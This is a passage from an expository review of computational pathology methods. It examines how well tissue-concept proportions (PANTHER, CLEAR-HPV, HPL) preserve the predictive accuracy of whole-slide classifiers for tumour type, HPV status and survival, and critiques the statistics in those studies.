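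Song and colleagues used a linear classifier to compare several shorter descriptions with the full one. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes, for 30 types of brain tumour and two types of lung cancer. For prostate cancer grading, it gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| What the description keeps | Brain tumours | Lung cancer | Prostate grade |
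|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tiles in each of 16 concepts | 0.038 | 0.429 | below 0 |
| Plain average of all tile embeddings | 0.033 | 0.571 | below 0 |
| Proportion, mean and variances of the smallest concept | 0.038 | 0.602 | 0.071 |
| Proportion, mean and variances of the largest concept | 0.471 | 0.857 | 0.631 |
| Means and variances, averaged over the concepts | 0.497 | 0.888 | 0.663 |
| One embedding per concept, with all proportions set equal | 0.700 | 0.950 | 0.817 |
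| Everything | 0.691 | 0.939 | 0.866 |

Tile counts alone classify tumours no better than guessing, which would score 0.033 for brain tumours and 0.5 for lung cancer. They also fail to predict survival, with concordance indices between 0.44 and 0.58 on nine test sets. Song and colleagues conclude that counts are not enough without a description of the tissue.

Other results from the same experiments make this hard to accept. A pathologist matched two of the 16 lung concepts to adenocarcinoma and one to squamous cell carcinoma, and these appeared almost exclusively on slides of the matching cancer. Their shares alone should separate the two cancers well, yet the classifier that used tile counts for the same starting centroids scored below chance. The plain average's score is just as suspicious. By PANTHER's formulas, the sum of the concept means weighted by their shares, Σ_k *π*_k *μ*_k, is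 exactly the plain average of all tile embeddings. The description that scored 0.497 on brain tumours therefore consists of the plain average, which scored 0.033 on its own, and the averaged variances. A failure in training seems the more likely explanation for the difference, though the variances could in principle account for all of it.

The training settings suggest how that could happen. With about 1,160 brain tumour slides for training, batches of 32 and up to 20 passes through the data, the classifier received at most about 740 updates. The learning rate started at 0.0001 and fell towards zero along a cosine curve. The AdamW optimiser typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update, so a weight could change by about 0.04 in total. Such small changes add up over PANTHER's 32,784 inputs, but they have little effect on a classifier whose only inputs are 16 proportions.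 If the inputs were instead raw counts in the thousands, each update could change the scores a great deal. In either case, the experiment doesn't establish how accurately a classifier can predict from proportions alone.

Comparing the last two rows is more informative. Setting all proportions equal made no real difference for brain tumours or lung cancer, so the concept embeddings were sufficient there. It reduced performance by 0.05 on prostate grading, where relative amounts matter because the grade depends on the most common and second most common growth patterns. Even setting the proportions equal doesn't fully remove their influence, because it changes which tiles go into each embedding, and the embeddings can then reflect the proportions indirectly.

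### Spatial arrangement

Immune cells scattered throughout a tumour can give the same shares as immune cells held back at its edge, because rearranging the tiles doesn't change the shares. It also doesn't change the prediction of an attention-pooling classifier that scores each tile separately, because *z* is a sum over tiles that doesn't include their positions. Both the shares and the prediction still respond to arrangement inside a tile, which is about 0.13 mm wide at the usual magnification and shows dozens of cells.

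Losing positions matters if the aim is to predict the true label, or if the base classifier uses positions. In *Classifying Whole Slide Images*, Nguyen, Nibali and colleagues (2023) compared models with different amounts of spatial context on four tasks to measure how much positions help. The simplest model scores every tile separately and classifies the slide by its most confident tile. Its AUC for finding metastases in lymph nodes was 0.952, compared with 0.964 for the best model. The corresponding figures were 0.940 and 0.965 for lung cancer types, 0.991 and 0.993 for kidney cancer types, and 0.879 and 0.916 for breast cancer types. The model with the most spatial context was never the best. These results suggest that layout beyond the tile adds little on such tasks, but they don't directly test proportions, since a model that relies on one tile doesn't use proportions either.

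A weak gain from spatial models could also mean that they fail to learn from the positions they receive. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a two-part model. One part computes soft concept proportions and predicts from them with a small neural network. The other links each tile to its eight nearest neighbours on the slide, lets linked tiles exchange information, and adds a correction to the score. Li and colleagues train the proportions part first, then freeze it and train the correction. On an artificial task that depends on arrangement, this gave an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.684 when they trained both parts together.

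Their explanation is that the update to the spatial part is proportional to the model's remaining error. If the proportions already give a positive slide a probability of 0.95, the error is 0.05, a tenth of what it would be at a probability of 0.5, so the updates to the spatial part are correspondingly weaker. They present this as a hypothesis and note that freezing the first part doesn't guarantee larger updates.

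The two-stage model improved the average result on eight of nine real tasks (four classification and five survival), and four of these improvements were statistically significant after adjustment for multiple testing. When Li and colleagues scrambled the neighbourhoods, performance fell close to that of the proportions alone, so the trained model depended on arrangement. A correction without access to positions also recovered part of the gain. That part must come from details of appearance that the proportions had dropped, such as the differences within a concept described above.

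Arrangement can also carry information without changing any predicted class. Suppose the proportions alone give a group of slides an 80% probability of cancer, and adding the arrangement changes this to 70% for some and 90% for others. The probabilities become more accurate, but every slide is still classified as cancer, so accuracy stays the same. AUC could rise because the slides are ranked differently.

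### The amount of tissue

Shares don't record absolute amounts, and slides differ in how much tissue they hold. In CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients, *BagShift* (2026) counted between 112 and 23,759 tiles per slide, with a median of 5,137. A 1% share is about one tile on the smallest slide and about 238 on the largest.

Like proportions, attention pooling ignores the number of tiles on a slide. Duplicating every tile would halve each attention weight and leave *z* unchanged. A summary therefore doesn't need the total to reproduce such a classifier's predictions. But without it, the summary can do worse than other methods at predicting labels that depend on size, such as tumour stage. Multiplying each unweighted share by the number of tiles *N* recovers the counts. This doesn't work for attention-weighted shares, because the same share can come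 from many tiles with little attention or a few tiles with a lot.

### Rare findings

A small metastasis may fill 20 of the 20,000 tiles on a slide, an unweighted share of 0.1%. If the lesion concept wrongly receives between 0.1% and 0.5% of the normal tiles, depending on the slide, some healthy slides will have a larger lesion share than some slides with cancer. K-means may not form a lesion concept at all, because giving so few tiles their own centroid hardly reduces the total distance it minimises.

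Attention can change this completely. If each lesion tile has 500 times the attention weight of a normal tile, the lesion's share becomes

(20 × 500) / (20 × 500 + 19,980) ≈ 33%.

Attention weights grow exponentially with the attention scores, so a score difference of only 6.2 makes one weight 500 times another. If the clustering also uses these weights, the 20 tiles supply a third of the slide's total weight, which makes a separate lesion concept much more likely.

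The same share determines what the base classifier can detect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *w*·*μ*_k is 3 for lesion tiles and −1 for normal tiles, with *b* = 0. Then the score is positive only if the lesion's attention-weighted share exceeds 25%. With 500 times the attention, the score is 0.33 and the classifier detects the metastasis. With 200 times the attention, the share is 17%, the score is −0.33, and the classifier misses it. Su, Rezapour and colleagues (2023), in *Attention2Minority*, argue more generally that normal tiles pull a weighted-average slide embedding towards the embeddings of healthy slides unless those tiles have very small weights.

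Real classifiers miss small lesions for this reason. In CAMELYON16, the tumour can make up less than 0.5% of the tissue on a cancer slide, and Su and colleagues show an attention model that largely overlooks such a tumour. Before pooling, they discarded the tiles that most resembled tissue from healthy slides, which raised the ratio of tumour to normal tiles two- to fourfold. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.92 but found only 37 of the 49 cancer slides in the test set (76%).

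Better encoders have improved predictions. In *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026), an attention model with embeddings from UNI2, a newer pathology encoder, classified 89.7% of the test slides correctly, compared with 62% for calling every slide healthy. The AUC of Nguyen and colleagues' single-tile model rose from 0.800 with an encoder trained on everyday photographs to 0.952 with one trained on seven cancer datasets.

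However, a high attention-weighted share is a poor guide to lesion size. With the same factor of 500, a tumour that fills 20 tiles has a share of 33% and one that fills 2,000 has a share of 98%, so a hundredfold difference in area becomes a threefold difference in the summary. Attention may also be high in only part of a tumour. *Task-oriented Embedding Counts* (2024) compared slide classifiers with pathologists' tumour outlines in CAMELYON16 and found that most of the classifiers focus on a few tiles, since a single positive tile is enough to make the slide positive.

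Song and colleagues call the search for small metastases a "needle-in-a-haystack" task and contrast it with "panoramic" tasks, such as predicting survival, which depend on the mixture of tissues across the whole slide. Unweighted proportions suit panoramic tasks, while attention-weighted ones could in principle suit both. Neither Song and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues tested their summaries on small metastases, so the claim that attention weighting helps with rare findings is based on the arithmetic of weighted proportions and on the performance of attention classifiers themselves.

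## How much accuracy remains when the concepts come from the classifier itself?

CLEAR-HPV summarises a classifier's own embeddings, and Qin and colleagues measured how much of its performance the summary keeps when each slide is reduced to the shares of ten concepts. Their main test used 106 slides from 102 patients with head and neck cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides and molecular data. Of these patients, 38 were HPV-positive and 64 were HPV-negative. Pathologists can't reliably tell the two groups apart on an ordinary slide because the tumours look too similar, so hospitals rely on molecular tests or special stains.

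In each round of a ten-fold cross-validation, Qin and colleagues learned the concepts and the prediction rule from nine tenths of the data and tested them on the remaining tenth. The table gives averages over the ten test groups. *Precision* is the share of positive predictions that are correct, and *recall* is the share of HPV-positive cases that the method finds. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two and is high only if both are high.

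| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM, the base classifier | 0.765 ± 0.063 | 0.863 ± 0.051 | 0.788 | 0.673 | 0.696 |
| CLEAR-HPV, attention-weighted | 0.784 ± 0.141 | 0.843 ± 0.117 | 0.797 | 0.623 | 0.715 |
| CLEAR-HPV, unweighted | 0.749 ± 0.119 | 0.889 ± 0.078 | 0.770 | 0.633 | 0.684 |
| Clusters of the encoder's embeddings | 0.709 ± 0.126 | 0.847 ± 0.139 | 0.648 | 0.835 | 0.714 |
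| Dirichlet concepts | 0.646 ± 0.071 | 0.641 ± 0.134 | 0.475 | 0.200 | 0.266 |
| Attention heatmap | 0.538 ± 0.110 | 0.674 ± 0.147 | 0.503 | 0.606 | 0.538 |
| Always answering "negative" | 0.627 | 0.5 | – | 0 | – |

Replacing CLAM with the attention-weighted summary lowered the AUC by 0.020, while the unweighted summary raised it by 0.026. Always answering "negative" would be correct for 64 of the 102 patients. CLAM was correct for about 78, the attention-weighted summary for about 80 and the unweighted summary for about 76. A difference of two patients is very small, and the methods rank differently by AUC and accuracy. On these figures, the summaries perform about as well as CLAM, and there is no good reason to prefer one summary over the other.

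The unweighted summary's higher AUC is still a little surprising, because Qin and colleagues found that the average positive and negative slides differed more clearly in their attention-weighted shares than in their unweighted ones. But a larger gap between averages doesn't guarantee a higher AUC. If attention also makes the shares vary more among slides of the same class, the two classes can overlap as much as they do without weighting.

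### One number per slide

All the CLEAR-HPV figures in the table come from a rule that adds up a slide's shares of the marked concepts (those with a higher average share in HPV-positive training slides) and compares the sum with a threshold. In effect, the rule merges the ten concepts into two groups, and its prediction is based only on the proportion of the slide that belongs to the marked group.

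The training data are used to choose first one of 1,022 possible sets of marked concepts, and then a threshold. The AUC depends only on which concepts are marked, while accuracy, precision and recall also depend on the threshold.

A single sum of tissue shares ranks patients impressively well. The rule has little room to fit chance patterns in the roughly 92 training patients because it can't adjust the weight of any concept. But the result doesn't show whether all ten concepts are needed, or how well a classifier could do using the ten shares individually.

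Because every marked concept counts fully, the rule can rank two slides in the wrong order. Suppose a positive slide is 30% basaloid tumour, 20% keratinising tumour and 50% stroma, and a negative slide is 10% basaloid, 15% keratinising and 75% stroma. If only basaloid tumour is marked, the slides score 0.30 and 0.10, which is the right order. But if the positive training slides happen to contain slightly more stroma on average, stroma is marked too. The scores then become 0.80 and 0.85, so the negative slide ranks higher.

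Logistic regression can avoid this error by giving stroma a coefficient near zero. Qin and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the same shares for both HPV status and survival, but they report the numbers only in supplementary tables. Such a model could do better than the rule, but it could also do worse on new patients because each training set contains only about 34 HPV-positive patients.

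### Clusters from the encoder

The baselines help show whether the concepts have to come from the classifier. In one, Qin and colleagues ran k-means directly on the UNI embeddings, so the HPV labels influenced only the rule. This gave an AUC of 0.847, slightly above the 0.843 of the attention-weighted summary.

The fairest comparison is with the unweighted summary, because both methods count every tile equally and differ only in the embeddings they cluster. Using the classifier's embeddings raised the AUC from 0.847 to 0.889. If the gain is real, training on HPV labels makes the concepts somewhat more useful for predicting HPV. But a general pathology encoder and a rule fitted to the labels already achieved most of the performance.

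The encoder clusters have a lower accuracy, 0.709, mainly because the rule's threshold led to more positive predictions. With these clusters, the rule found about 32 of the 38 HPV-positive patients, compared with about 24 for either version of CLEAR-HPV. But 35% of its positive predictions were wrong, compared with 20% for the attention-weighted summary. A different threshold would change this balance without changing the AUC.

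Qin and colleagues write that baselines outside the h-space, the space of CLAM's own tile embeddings, performed substantially worse. Their table supports this for the heatmap but not for the encoder clusters. The Dirichlet concepts baseline, a probabilistic model inspired by PACE, also weakens the claim, because it uses the h-space yet had the lowest AUC of all, 0.641. It found only a fifth of the HPV-positive patients, and its accuracy was barely above that of always answering "negative". How a method forms its concepts evidently matters at least as much as where the embeddings come from.

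The attention heatmap baseline scores a slide by the proportion of tiles whose attention exceeds a fixed threshold, without using concepts to distinguish kinds of tissue. Like CLEAR-HPV's rule, it reduces the slide to one number, but its AUC was only 0.674, and it was less accurate than giving every slide the same answer.

Another argument for the classifier's concepts is that they line up better with the two classes. Qin and colleagues measured how strongly one class dominates each concept's average share, and the attention-weighted concepts scored higher than the encoder clusters, as we would expect from embeddings trained on HPV labels. This alignment may make the average profiles easier to read, but it didn't produce a higher AUC than the encoder clusters.

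### Other base classifiers

Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same patients with three other base classifiers: ABMIL, which uses the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues; TransMIL, which adds transformer layers; and MHMIL, which runs several sets of attention weights in parallel.

| Base classifier | AUC, original | AUC, attention-weighted shares | AUC, unweighted shares | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, attention-weighted shares | Accuracy, unweighted shares |
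|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM | 0.863 | 0.843 | 0.889 | 0.765 | 0.784 | 0.749 |
| ABMIL | 0.879 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.818 | 0.799 | 0.810 |
| TransMIL | 0.899 | 0.863 | 0.841 | 0.784 | 0.765 | 0.784 |
| MHMIL | 0.879 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.791 | 0.782 | 0.794 |

The attention-weighted summaries had a lower AUC than the original in all four cases, by 0.020 to 0.036. For the unweighted summaries, the change in AUC ranged from a loss of 0.058 to a gain of 0.026. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.02. The consistent loss with attention weighting may reflect a small real effect, but the four results aren't independent because all four classifiers were tested on the same 102 patients, and a few patients with unusual tumours can shift every result in the same direction.

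The choice of encoder doesn't seem to matter much either. Qin and colleagues replaced UNI with ResNet50, a conventional image network, and report comparable performance.

### What ten small test groups can establish

Each test group has only about ten patients, so if a classifier's true AUC is 0.86, its measured AUC should vary between groups by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.14. The average over all ten groups has a standard error of about 0.04, which is still larger than the changes of −0.020 and +0.026 for CLAM. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because any two of the ten training sets share most of their patients and so the ten results aren't independent.

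Qin and colleagues don't define the ± figures in the main text, but these are probably standard deviations over the test groups. For the summaries of CLAM they are 0.117 and 0.078, which is plausible for groups of ten. For the four base classifiers they range from 0.051 to 0.068, about half the spread that chance should produce. This could be luck, or the base classifiers' figures may come from larger test groups, in which case the table would compare a classifier and its summary on different sets of patients. However, the article describes one consistent ten-fold procedure.

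The F1 of the attention-weighted summary also looks odd. It is reported as 0.715, but an average F1 can't be higher than the F1 computed from the average precision and recall, which is 0.699 here. Perhaps the average leaves out a test group in which the rule found no positive patient, because precision and recall are then both zero and the usual formula for F1 divides by zero.

Even if every result is recorded correctly, similar averages don't establish that a summary performs as well as its base classifier, because a small study can easily fail to detect a real loss. To establish this, researchers would have to decide before the experiment how large a loss they would accept, then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies within that margin.

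The difference should be *paired*, meaning that both methods score the same patients. Some patients are hard for both, so part of the random error cancels when we subtract one AUC from the other. If the AUCs have standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error of the difference is

√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*ρs*₁*s*₂).

If both AUCs have a standard error of 0.04, the standard error of their difference is 0.057 when the errors are unrelated and 0.025 when their correlation is 0.8. Equivalence tests usually use a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side. If the correlation is 0.8 and the margin is 0.05, the interval for the change in AUC would run from about −0.06 to +0.02 for the attention-weighted summary. That interval includes losses greater than the margin, so the study couldn't confirm equivalence even though the observed loss was only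 0.020. For the unweighted summary, the interval would run from −0.02 to +0.07, which would rule out a loss of 0.05.

These conclusions depend heavily on the assumed correlation. A study that observed a loss of 0.020 would need about 200 patients to rule out a loss of 0.05 if the correlation is 0.8, and nearly 1,000 if the errors are uncorrelated. The article reports neither paired differences nor a margin, but the paired results must exist, because Qin and colleagues computed a "recovery score" by comparing each summary with CLAM within the same fold.

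Other researchers could also calculate them, because the TCGA slides are public and Qin and colleagues state that their code, preprocessing scripts and trained models are available on GitHub and Zenodo. The work appeared as a preprint in February 2026 and in the journal *Patterns* in June. There seems to be no independent replication so far.

### Cervical cancer

Qin and colleagues next took the base classifier, concepts, marks and threshold they had learned from head and neck cancer and applied them unchanged to slides from other collections. The first was TCGA's cervical cancer slides, from 146 patients of whom only eight were HPV-negative.

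The last two columns of the table are approximate patient counts that follow from the reported precision and recall.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | HPV-positive patients identified (of 138) | HPV-negative patients identified (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM | 0.593 | 0.684 | 80 | 6 |
| CLEAR-HPV, attention-weighted | 0.756 | 0.650 | 107 | 3 |
| CLEAR-HPV, unweighted | 0.748 | 0.671 | 106 | 4 |
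| Always answering "positive" | 0.945 | 0.5 | 138 | 0 |

Accuracy rose by about 0.16 while the AUC fell slightly. Predictions from the summaries were positive for about three quarters of the patients, compared with 56% for CLAM. Almost everyone in this group is positive, so predicting positive more often is enough to raise accuracy. Predicting positive for every patient, without using the slides, is far more accurate than all three methods.

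The summaries were worse than CLAM at recognising the HPV-negative patients. The average of the two classes' accuracies is about 0.67 for CLAM and about 0.60 for the summaries. Eight patients are too few to be confident about this difference, but the figures don't support the idea that the summaries transferred better.

Always answering "positive" would give a precision of 0.945 and an F1 of 0.972. CLAM's precision was 0.977 and that of the summaries about 0.96, which Qin and colleagues call extremely high. CLAM's F1 was only 0.716 and that of the summaries about 0.85. The AUC is the only measure in the table that the constant answer can't inflate, but it is very uncertain here because only eight patients were negative. With so few, random scores would give AUCs that vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. CLAM's 0.684 is less than two standard deviations above chance, and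 the attention-weighted summary's 0.650 is about one and a half.

Qin and colleagues changed their interpretation between versions of the article, although the numbers stayed the same. In the first preprint, they wrote that the summaries substantially improved accuracy and suggested that CLAM might have learned patterns specific to the original patients. In the journal version, they warned that the class imbalance affects accuracy-type measures and described the drop in AUC as a modest degradation. The later interpretation fits the data much better.

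### A cohort without positive cases

The second external test used 368 head and neck slides from 112 patients of the Clinical Proteomic Tumor Analysis Consortium (CPTAC). Different laboratories had prepared and scanned these slides, so the test could show whether the concepts depend on TCGA's staining or scanners. All the patients were HPV-negative, so a model that always answered "negative" would have an accuracy of 1. Accuracy was 0.704 for CLAM, 0.824 for the attention-weighted summary and 0.896 for the unweighted one.

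This cohort has no positive cases, so accuracy is the share of negative cases that a method classifies correctly. The summaries reduced false alarms from about 30% to 18% or 10%, which would be valuable if they still detected HPV-positive tumours, but this cohort can't be used to check that. A stricter threshold would also have reduced CLAM's false alarms, but CLAM would then miss more positive cases.

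A shift in threshold alone arguably doesn't explain both external results. Compared with CLAM, the summaries classified more cervical cancer patients and fewer CPTAC patients as positive, so they moved towards the correct majority both times, which counts in their favour. The unweighted summary classified about 75% of the cervical cancer patients and 10% of the CPTAC patients as positive, whereas CLAM classified 56% and 30% as positive.

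However, HPV status almost coincides with the collection. Nearly all the cervical patients are positive and all the CPTAC patients are negative, and the two groups also differ in organ and slide preparation. Concepts that responded to cervical tissue, or to the appearance of one laboratory's slides, could produce the same pattern. Evidence for HPV itself would require separating positive and negative patients within the same collection. The cervical slides allow only a weak test of this, and the summaries did slightly worse than CLAM on it. A more useful external test would need a head and neck cohort from another hospital with substantial numbers of both positive and negative patients.

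### Survival

Qin and colleagues also used the HPV concepts to predict which TCGA head and neck patients had died. They kept the base classifier they had trained for HPV and did not adapt the concepts to survival.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAM | 0.734 ± 0.086 | 0.840 ± 0.081 | 0.668 | 0.673 |
| CLEAR-HPV, attention-weighted | 0.715 ± 0.121 | 0.785 ± 0.134 | 0.665 | 0.558 |
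| CLEAR-HPV, unweighted | 0.700 ± 0.139 | 0.766 ± 0.114 | 0.675 | 0.530 |

The AUC fell by 0.055 with attention-weighted shares and by 0.074 with unweighted ones. Qin and colleagues describe the performance as broadly comparable, but these losses are clearly larger than the changes for HPV status with the same base classifier. The main article doesn't give the number of deaths, so the accuracies can't be compared with the accuracy of always giving the same answer.

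The larger drop for survival may occur because the summary discards differences within a concept, such as how irregular the tumour nuclei are. These differences may matter little for HPV status but a great deal for survival. CLAM's embeddings can still contain them, even though the model wasn't trained to predict survival. With so few patients, the larger drop could also be partly due to chance.

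Using AUC simplifies the task because it treats survival as a yes-or-no outcome. Unlike with the concordance index, a patient whose records end after six months can count as a survivor, just like one who is alive after ten years.

We also don't know whether the shares help predict survival beyond what HPV status already predicts, or by how much. Patients with HPV-positive tumours tend to live longer, so any summary that predicts HPV status should also predict survival to some extent. On average, survivors did have a larger share of the concept that is more common in HPV-positive slides, and patients who died had a larger share of the one that is common in HPV-negative slides. Predicting survival among the HPV-negative patients alone would show whether the shares add information, but the article reports no such analysis, and 64 patients would be a small group for it.

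## How well do proportions predict when the concepts are learned without labels?

Concepts that come from a trained classifier have an advantage in prediction because their definitions already contain part of the classifier's output. For example, an HPV classifier might learn to place tiles typical of HPV-positive slides at one end of its embedding space and all other tiles at the other end. Clustering would find these two groups, and the proportion of tiles in each would predict HPV status well even if neither group matched a kind of tissue that a pathologist would recognise.

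HPL rules this out because it groups tiles by appearance alone. It first uses the diagnosis when a regression assigns a weight to each share. If the shares predict the diagnosis, the mixture of tissues on the slide must carry information about it. HPL also has no base classifier, so its results measure how well the shares predict the true labels, not fidelity to a classifier. Researchers have applied HPL to cancers of the lung, the lining of the lung, the colon and the skin.

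### Telling tumour types apart

Distinguishing lung adenocarcinoma from lung squamous cell carcinoma is a natural first test, because pathologists separate them largely by how the tissue grows. Claudio Quiros and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the concept shares of 1,021 TCGA slides (513 adenocarcinoma, 508 squamous cell carcinoma). In each of five folds, the training, validation and test slides came from different hospitals, so the model could not gain accuracy by recognising the staining of a hospital that sent mostly one type of cancer. This split also kept each patient's slides together, since they all came from one hospital.

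The average AUC was 0.930, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.913 to 0.949. On 138 slides from New York University, it was 0.990, with a reported interval of 0.988 to 0.992. This second interval probably describes how much the five fitted regressions differed. It is too narrow to describe the uncertainty from testing so few slides, which is closer to ±0.016.

The training and test hospitals were not fully separate. The encoder had trained on tiles from 678 randomly chosen TCGA slides, which must have included some from the test hospitals. Claudio Quiros and colleagues also used a single set of clusters for all five folds, after checking that clusters from different folds performed similarly. Neither step involved labels, so the effect on the AUC is probably small. The NYU slides were not used in either step, so the 0.990 is the cleaner result.

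The model did better on slides from a new hospital, NYU, than on slides from its own collection, which is unusual. Claudio Quiros and colleagues suggest that the NYU labels were more reliable because the pathologists there had confirmed difficult diagnoses with antibody stains. Only about half of the tissue on the NYU slides was tumour, so a large amount of irrelevant tissue evidently did little to reduce the model's performance.

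Song and colleagues' classifier could not separate the same two cancers using tile counts. HPL succeeds with the same kind of information, although its encoder and clusters are different. The earlier classifier therefore more likely failed because it was not trained properly than because the proportions contained no useful information.

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung, is a harder case. Seyedshahi, Rakovic and colleagues (2025), in *A histomorphological atlas of resected mesothelioma discovered by self-supervised learning*, described 3,446 slides from 485 patients by the shares of 47 concepts. They used these shares to predict whether a tumour was epithelioid (made of rounded or cube-like cells) or at least partly made of elongated spindle cells. The AUC was 0.88 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.80 on 86 TCGA slides from 74 other patients.

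Seyedshahi and colleagues state that no patient appeared in both the training and the test set. With about seven slides per patient, a random split of the slides would have put tissue from the same tumour into both. They also thinned out the epithelioid slides, which outnumbered the others by almost three to one, with a procedure that removes redundant and noisy examples. They don't say whether they did this only to the training slides. If they also removed ambiguous slides from the test folds, the 0.88 would be too high, and part of the drop to 0.80 would not be due to the change of hospital.

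### Predicting survival and recurrence

For survival, the HPL studies replace logistic regression with *Cox regression*. This models a patient's death rate at time *t* as

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*_K*x*_K),

where *h*₀ is a baseline rate common to all patients, *x*_k is the log-ratio value of concept *k*, and *b*_k is a coefficient that the regression learns. In mesothelioma, the concept that pathologists named "disorderly spindle cells" had a coefficient of 0.052. A tenfold increase in its share, relative to the geometric mean of all the shares, therefore raises the predicted death rate by about 13%. The coefficient for "dense lymphocytes", a type of immune cell, was −0.062, so the same increase lowers the death rate by about 13%. Each tissue contributes a little, and the prediction depends on the whole mixture.

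Liu, Polack and colleagues (2025) used the same approach for colon cancer in *Self-supervised learning reveals clinically relevant histomorphological patterns for therapeutic strategies*. Coudray, Juarez and colleagues (2023) applied it to squamous cell carcinoma of the skin in a preprint, *Self-supervised artificial intelligence predicts recurrence, metastasis and disease specific death*. The table gives the concordance indices from all four studies, with 95% confidence intervals where the main results include them.

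| Cancer and outcome | Patients | Concordance index |
|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma, death | 443 from TCGA | 0.60 (0.56–0.63) |
| Lung adenocarcinoma, death | 276 from NYU, after training on TCGA | 0.65 (0.63–0.67) |
| Lung adenocarcinoma, recurrence | the same 276 from NYU | 0.74 (0.70–0.80) |
| Mesothelioma, death | 485 from Leicester | 0.65 |
| Mesothelioma, death | 74 from TCGA, after training on Leicester | 0.65 |
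| Colon cancer, death | 405 from a clinical trial, after training on TCGA | 0.65 (0.55–0.74) |
| Skin cancer, recurrence, spread or death from it | 123 from two hospitals | 0.73 |

Each patient counts as one case in these regressions. The lung, mesothelioma and skin studies combine a patient's tiles into one vector. Liu and colleagues had 435 training slides from 428 patients and split them into folds by patient, while the trial supplied one slide per patient.

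An index of 0.65 means the model has a real but modest ability to rank patients, and this held up well in patients from other hospitals. Recurrence seems easier to predict than death. Most of these studies count deaths from any cause, including deaths from heart disease that no model could predict from a tumour slide, whereas recurrence depends more directly on the tumour. The 0.74 needs some caution because only about 50 of the NYU patients had a recurrence, and the training and test data all came from that one hospital.

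The colon study included 1,213 trial patients, but the external test of survival used only the 405 who received standard chemotherapy. The others had received bevacizumab, which was associated with worse survival in this trial. Liu and colleagues did not expect a model built from ordinary TCGA patients to work for the bevacizumab group, so they fitted a separate regression to it. They also tested a model that used age, sex, tumour stage and the amount of stroma on the 405 patients. That model reached only 0.58, with an interval of 0.49 to 0.67.

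That comparison favours the proportions less than it appears to, because the two intervals overlap widely and the trial admitted only patients with stage III or high-risk stage II tumours. Tumour stage is usually one of the best predictors of survival, but it can't separate patients well when nearly all of them have a similar stage. The death rates after adjustment for the clinical variables are better evidence. Patients whom the proportions placed in the high-risk half had 2.5 times the adjusted death rate of the others (95% interval 1.18 to 5.31), so the proportions seem to add information beyond the standard clinical record.

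Claudio Quiros and colleagues similarly compared the shares with the grade that pathologists assign to lung adenocarcinoma. On 256 slides, the concordance index for recurrence was 0.72 for the shares and 0.64 for the grade. The intervals again overlap, and the grade is at a disadvantage because it takes only a few values, so many pairs of patients tie, while the regression on the shares gives almost every patient a different risk. The regression was also trained on other patients at the same hospital.

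### How supervised slide classifiers compare

A summary can have a good AUC and still discard useful information, as it would if proportions reached 0.93 and a classifier given every tile embedding reached 0.97 on the same slides. Measuring the loss requires both models to use the same patients and folds, and preferably the same encoder. Most comparisons in the HPL studies don't meet these conditions.

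| Task and measure | Proportions | Supervised model | Basis of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer type, AUC | 0.930 | 0.915 to 0.968 | Figures quoted from other publications |
| Lung survival in TCGA, concordance | 0.60 | 0.548 | Quoted figure, same public collection |
| Mesothelioma survival in TCGA, concordance | 0.65 | 0.656 | Quoted figure, same public collection |
| Colon cancer survival, concordance | 0.65 | 0.65 | Quoted figure, different patients |
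| Mesothelioma type and survival | Better | Worse | Same embeddings and folds |
| Skin cancer outcome, AUC | 0.689 | 0.675 | Supervised model trained within the same study |

The AUCs for lung cancer type come from methods that split the slides differently. Splitting by hospital is a stricter test than splitting at random, so the gap between 0.930 and 0.968 could be due entirely to the harder test. It could also be a real loss in performance, and which explanation is right can't be determined from the published numbers.

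The lung survival figure of 0.548 comes from an attention-based MIL model that used slides alone. Adding gene activity raised it to 0.59. Claudio Quiros and colleagues also retrained their encoder on all the training tiles, using a split similar to the one in the earlier work, and again obtained 0.60. This makes the comparison about as close as it can be when one figure is quoted from earlier work. But both models rank patients only slightly better than chance, and two weak predictors with similar scores may have missed different information. The slides could contain much more information about survival than either model captured.

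For eight other cancers, Claudio Quiros and colleagues used the share of a single concept as the risk score, with no regression. This score had a higher concordance index than the attention model for six of the cancers, the same index for melanoma, and a clearly lower one for cancer of the womb lining (0.57 against 0.64). The result is striking for such a simple score, but the figure for each cancer appears to be that of the most predictive of 34 concepts. If none of the 34 were related to survival and each index had a standard error of 0.03, the highest would still be about 0.56 by chance. Several of the reported values, which range from 0.57 to 0.63, are not far above that.

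Seyedshahi and colleagues ran the most informative comparison. They trained CLAM on the same 128-number tile embeddings that HPL had used for clustering, and tested it with matching folds. They report that the proportions consistently predicted both subtype and survival better than CLAM did, but the numbers are in the supplement rather than the main article.

The shares are computed from the tile embeddings and can't contain anything that the embeddings lack, so CLAM must have predicted worse because it failed to use information that was available to it. This is plausible with only 485 patients, since CLAM has to learn from their labels both which tiles matter and how to predict from them. The regression starts with 47 concepts already defined and learns only one coefficient for each. A summary that discards information can therefore predict better than a classifier that keeps it when there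 are few patients to learn from. With many thousands of patients, CLAM might predict better. The result also depends on HPL's rather small encoder, and a stronger one might have helped CLAM more than the proportions.

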